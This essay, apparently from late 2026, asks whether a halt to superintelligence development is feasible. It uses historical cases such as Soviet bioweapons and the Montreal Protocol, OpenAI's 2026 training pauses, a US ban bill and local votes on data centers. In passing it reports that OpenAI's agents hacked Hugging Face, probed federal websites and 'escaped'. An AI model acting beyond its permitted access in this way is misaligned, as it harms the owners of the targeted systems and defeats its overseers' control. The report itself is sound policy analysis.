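In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries. Germ weapons seemed to add little to a nuclear arsenal, and a successful programme might have shown poorer countries how to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 with an international ban on developing or possessing such weapons, but it had no inspectors.

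The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug business and secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

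*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a review of cases by AI Impacts, gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what the world condemned. The programme is also a good example of a failure of assurance, in which one side doesn't believe the other has stopped. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues were convinced the Americans were cheating too, although Nixon had closed the American programme.

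This is the most worrying case for a halt to the AI race. One of the two countries that mattered most cheated on a huge scale, and the other couldn't prove it. The damage was limited mainly because the secret weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, whereas a secret superintelligence might give its builder one. The case is a reason not to rely on promises, and no serious proposal for an AI treaty does. It doesn't show that a treaty with inspectors would have failed.

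### Closing the ozone hole

Companies once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Manufacturers disputed this for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, in September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote afterwards that well-informed observers had long thought such an agreement impossible.

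Governments later turned the cut into a ban, and every member of the United Nations joined. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poor ones to switch to other chemicals. Scientists also detected cheating, reporting in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012 and tracing much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

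The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful of these restraints, but it was also one of the easiest to agree on. Substitutes existed or were on the way, and the largest manufacturers expected to sell them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used US government estimates to argue that the country would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. In the two-developer game, this means halting alone was better than racing, so trust hardly mattered. A company or country that gave up superintelligence would have no substitute to sell. The monitoring worked, but it took about six years to expose the cheating, which is probably longer than a secret AI project would need.

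### How AI compares

| | Value to those who gave it up | Who had to stop | Chance of catching a cheat | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Mostly in the future | Research laboratories | Good, because scientists want to publish | Eight years from the moratorium to the first medicine |
| Cloned and edited babies | Low for most parents | Any clinic with the skills | Poor before a birth, better after it | Slow, because each attempt takes a pregnancy |
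| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Dozens of governments | Fairly good, because they need large plants | Years for each new country |
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Dozens of governments | Poor | Years |
| CFCs | Moderate, with substitutes available | A few dozen manufacturers and their governments | Good but slow | Decades |
| Superintelligence | Possibly higher than for any of the others | A few companies and two governments at present | Good for large training runs, poor for research and hidden chips | New models every few months |

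The small number of developers at the frontier clearly makes AI easier to restrain. The main obstacles are its value and the speed of its progress. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and governments won't have that long to act on AI if it keeps improving at its recent rate.

A fatalist could answer that the table's examples of cloning, germ weapons and CFCs don't count because those technologies weren't useful enough. This is partly right, since people gave up the less valuable technologies more completely. But if the fatalist treats giving up a technology as proof that it wasn't useful enough, no evidence could count against the claim. The claim then means only that people build whatever they want badly enough, and a campaign for a halt tries to change what they want.

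AI Impacts looked for cases in which the rewards were undeniably large. It calls them resisted technological temptations, which AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as situations where somebody could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. The definition includes dangers that the decision maker doesn't believe in. This fits AI well, because the Trump administration would have to hold back because of a danger it thinks overblown. The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases:

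- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by methods such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments.
- Nuclear power spread widely after the 1950s, but Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Some countries lose tens of billions of dollars a year by restricting it, as well as thousands of lives.
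- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until several vaccines had already been approved by the usual route.

AI Impacts concludes that social norms can overcome large incentives, especially when regulations back them up. Regulators have a reason to keep refusing approval, because officials are blamed for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something good. People also remember accidents and abuses for a long time. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. OpenAI's escaped agents could come to be cited in the same way.

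These cases should trouble supporters of a halt as well as fatalists. AI Impacts considers public support for the present nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", and if its estimates are right, the successful restraint of nuclear power led to deaths. Opponents of an AI pause fear a similar result, since a society able to stop dangerous technologies can also stop beneficial ones.

AI Impacts also gives reasons why AI could be harder to restrain. The biggest is that AI companies expect to keep a large share of the value they create. Society as a whole would have benefited from earlier vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more, so the company may have had little temptation to resist. Norms also stopped geoengineering while it was a small field, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Even then, the norm was fragile. Two years after the editor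 of a leading climate journal broke it, the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

Restricting the use of nuclear power slowed its development, since engineers who build few reactors don't learn to build them cheaply. Dangerous AI might advance inside a company with little public use, so rules about products wouldn't necessarily slow it down. The danger from nuclear power also grows roughly in proportion to the number of reactors, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, AI Impacts says, even restraint as effective as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

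### Cases picked because they worked

None of this shows how likely a halt would be to succeed. AI Impacts says it brainstorms possible cases, chooses a promising one and studies it. That is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but it leaves out failed attempts at restraint. The sample is also small. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in 2023, lists only three cases that AI Impacts had investigated, and it lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and various weapons as "plausible" cases that nobody had yet looked into.

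Failed attempts to restrain a technology are easy to find. In 1139 a church council forbade Christians to use crossbows against one another, but they kept doing so. At the Hague in 1899 European powers renounced shells designed to spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany, which had signed, released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres. If people had seriously tried to stop 100 technologies and succeeded with ten, the ten successes would disprove the claim that a technology can't be stopped, but it would still be right to expect the next attempt to fail.

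Fatalists choose their cases too, usually without noticing, because people remember the technologies around them and forget the ones that never arrived. From the late 1950s the American government wanted to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, and it carried out more than two dozen tests before giving up in the 1970s. Hardly anyone now thinks of this as a technology that people stopped. AI Impacts lists it among its plausible cases of restraint, but it also lists airships. Airships disappeared mostly because aeroplanes were better, so their decline isn't evidence that people can restrain a useful technology.

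Estimating how often restraint succeeds would require a list of every serious attempt and its outcome. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has made a start with a long list of possible cases, covering restraint that people chose alone, agreed on together or had forced on them. He rates how strong each restraint was and how well its lessons carry over to AI, but these ratings are his own judgment. Without a full count, we can't put a probability on success, but past cases can still refute the claim that no useful technology can be stopped. They also suggest that restraint is easier when there are few producers, cheating is easy to detect, an accident has caused alarm, and those who give up the technology can be offered something in return.

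### OpenAI stops twice

In 2026 OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, paused training of its best models, which many people had said competition would never allow. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced these measures on 18 August, said that the largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone added roughly a fifth to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

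Anthropic did not join in. A few days earlier it had argued that its safeguards were good enough and that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September Sam Altman told his staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. By then OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. OpenAI had evidently not lost its place in the race by pausing in August. A company short of computing power also gives up less by postponing a training run.

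The second pause came in late September. Condon (2026) reported it in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October and gave a different reason, that a research model had gained limited internet access.

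These pauses disprove the claim that a company in a race cannot stop. OpenAI stopped twice without a law, a treaty or a matching promise from anyone. But each pause lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume. Outsiders also couldn't verify that it had stopped. The company announced the two-week pause after it had ended, and if its dates for the second one are right, that pause began several days before the public heard of it. A rival government would want much better evidence before it stopped its own developers.

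OpenAI also never meant to give up the goal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, it asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Developers would then need federal approval before releasing advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

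Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely result of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Unlike the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", these employees were asking the government to stop part of their employers' work.

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither test is easy to apply to a system that doesn't exist yet. AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks, so a court would have to decide how many are enough, and nobody could safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. AI Impacts sees this as a general problem with AI. An inspector can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction,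 but a data center training a model looks much like one updating a search engine.

Fortune judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Trump also rejected a slowdown. He agreed to share information about AI dangers when he met Xi that week, but Condon reports that he later told journalists America was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people who wanted to slow AI down were trying to stop the country's progress because it was far ahead of China.

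The midterm elections on 3 November improved the bill's prospects somewhat. Krueger, the researcher behind the "hardwired pause", says many people had dismissed it as a messaging exercise. He quotes the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top her party's agenda when the new Congress meets in 2027. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even if the bill became law, it would bind only the United States.

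### Forty votes out of forty-one

The clearest victories of 2026 were local. In the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and went against the industry in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin will require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Some of the other measures were only advisory, so councils can ignore them.

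Data centers also mattered in larger races. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium on building them, beat Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, also called for a moratorium and was re-elected. Candidates win for many reasons, so these results don't show how many votes the issue changed.

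Krueger argues that voters want a pause on AI itself, as well as objecting to power bills and buildings. He runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI, and he relies on opinion polls, in which the share who want a stop depends heavily on the question. The ballot measures didn't ask about AI development. Trapnell reports that voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, links the results to anger about utility costs and pollution, and to a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports on Texas, where a tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost about $3.3 billion. An organiser there said that rural voters saw the people closing their schools giving billions to data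 centers. A voter could hold all these views without having an opinion on superintelligence.

The limits in the measures reflect this. If each AI chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, a 25-megawatt data center could run more than 16,000 of them, which is above the lower of Barnett's two figures for training a leading model. A threshold that protects a town's electricity supply could therefore allow a frontier training run, even if every town adopted it.

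Local opposition can still slow the race. Developers cancelled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 as communities resisted, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, and analysts at Morgan Stanley called public pushback "a binding constraint" on construction. Axios found that executives at several leading labs were surprised to hear how unpopular AI was, because they thought it was as inevitable as the internet. However, a shortage of data centers slows the race without a negotiated agreement, and it affects America more than China.

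### Whether data centers are a distraction

People who want to stop superintelligence could see these campaigns against data centers as competition for the same volunteers, money and attention. A town that keeps a data center out has solved its own problem, but the company can build in the next county or abroad. AI Impacts points out that norms about technology tend to be local. France kept building nuclear power stations while Italy banned them. Companies could also satisfy many of the voters who object by paying for their own electricity and giving up their tax breaks, which wouldn't slow the race. Krueger himself says that a moratorium on new data centers isn't enough.

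*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay for people worried about AI safety, takes the opposite view. It argues that everyday complaints about AI make it easier for those with power to act. Around 1900, journalists who attacked the big American trusts drew on public resentment and increased it, which helped Theodore Roosevelt break the trusts up. A hostile public also encourages whistleblowers and pushes companies into promises that activists can later hold them to. The essay adds that public opinion is better at blocking things than at starting them, which suits a campaign to block something.

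The essay admits this could backfire. Companies might respond with empty gestures or hide risky work, and politicians might decide China is the real threat and speed up AI development. One reader objected that many people who dislike AI also think superintelligence is a fairy tale companies tell to sell products. A movement that believes this might help stop a data center and then oppose a treaty as a waste of time.

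The history of nuclear power supports the more hopeful view. In 1964 local opponents defeated a plan for a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay in California. This was one of the early fights in local opposition that, according to AI Impacts, grew into a national movement. Some organisers of the later nuclear freeze campaign had first campaigned against power stations. But they needed a separate demand and argument for the freeze, because closing every reactor in America would not have removed any missiles. Opponents of data centers would similarly have to come to care about what companies do inside them, including those built elsewhere.

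The research on helplessness gives another reason to think local campaigns could prepare people for larger ones, since having made a difference once may protect people against giving up later. Granville's voters have now beaten an industry that seemed unstoppable, and researchers could find out whether this changes what they think about the race itself. The industry won only one of the 41 votes, so there are hardly any defeated campaigns to study, but researchers could compare the towns that voted with similar towns that had nothing on the ballot. They would need to ask residents of both whether they expect superintelligence, whether they think anyone can stop it, and whether they have done anything about it since.
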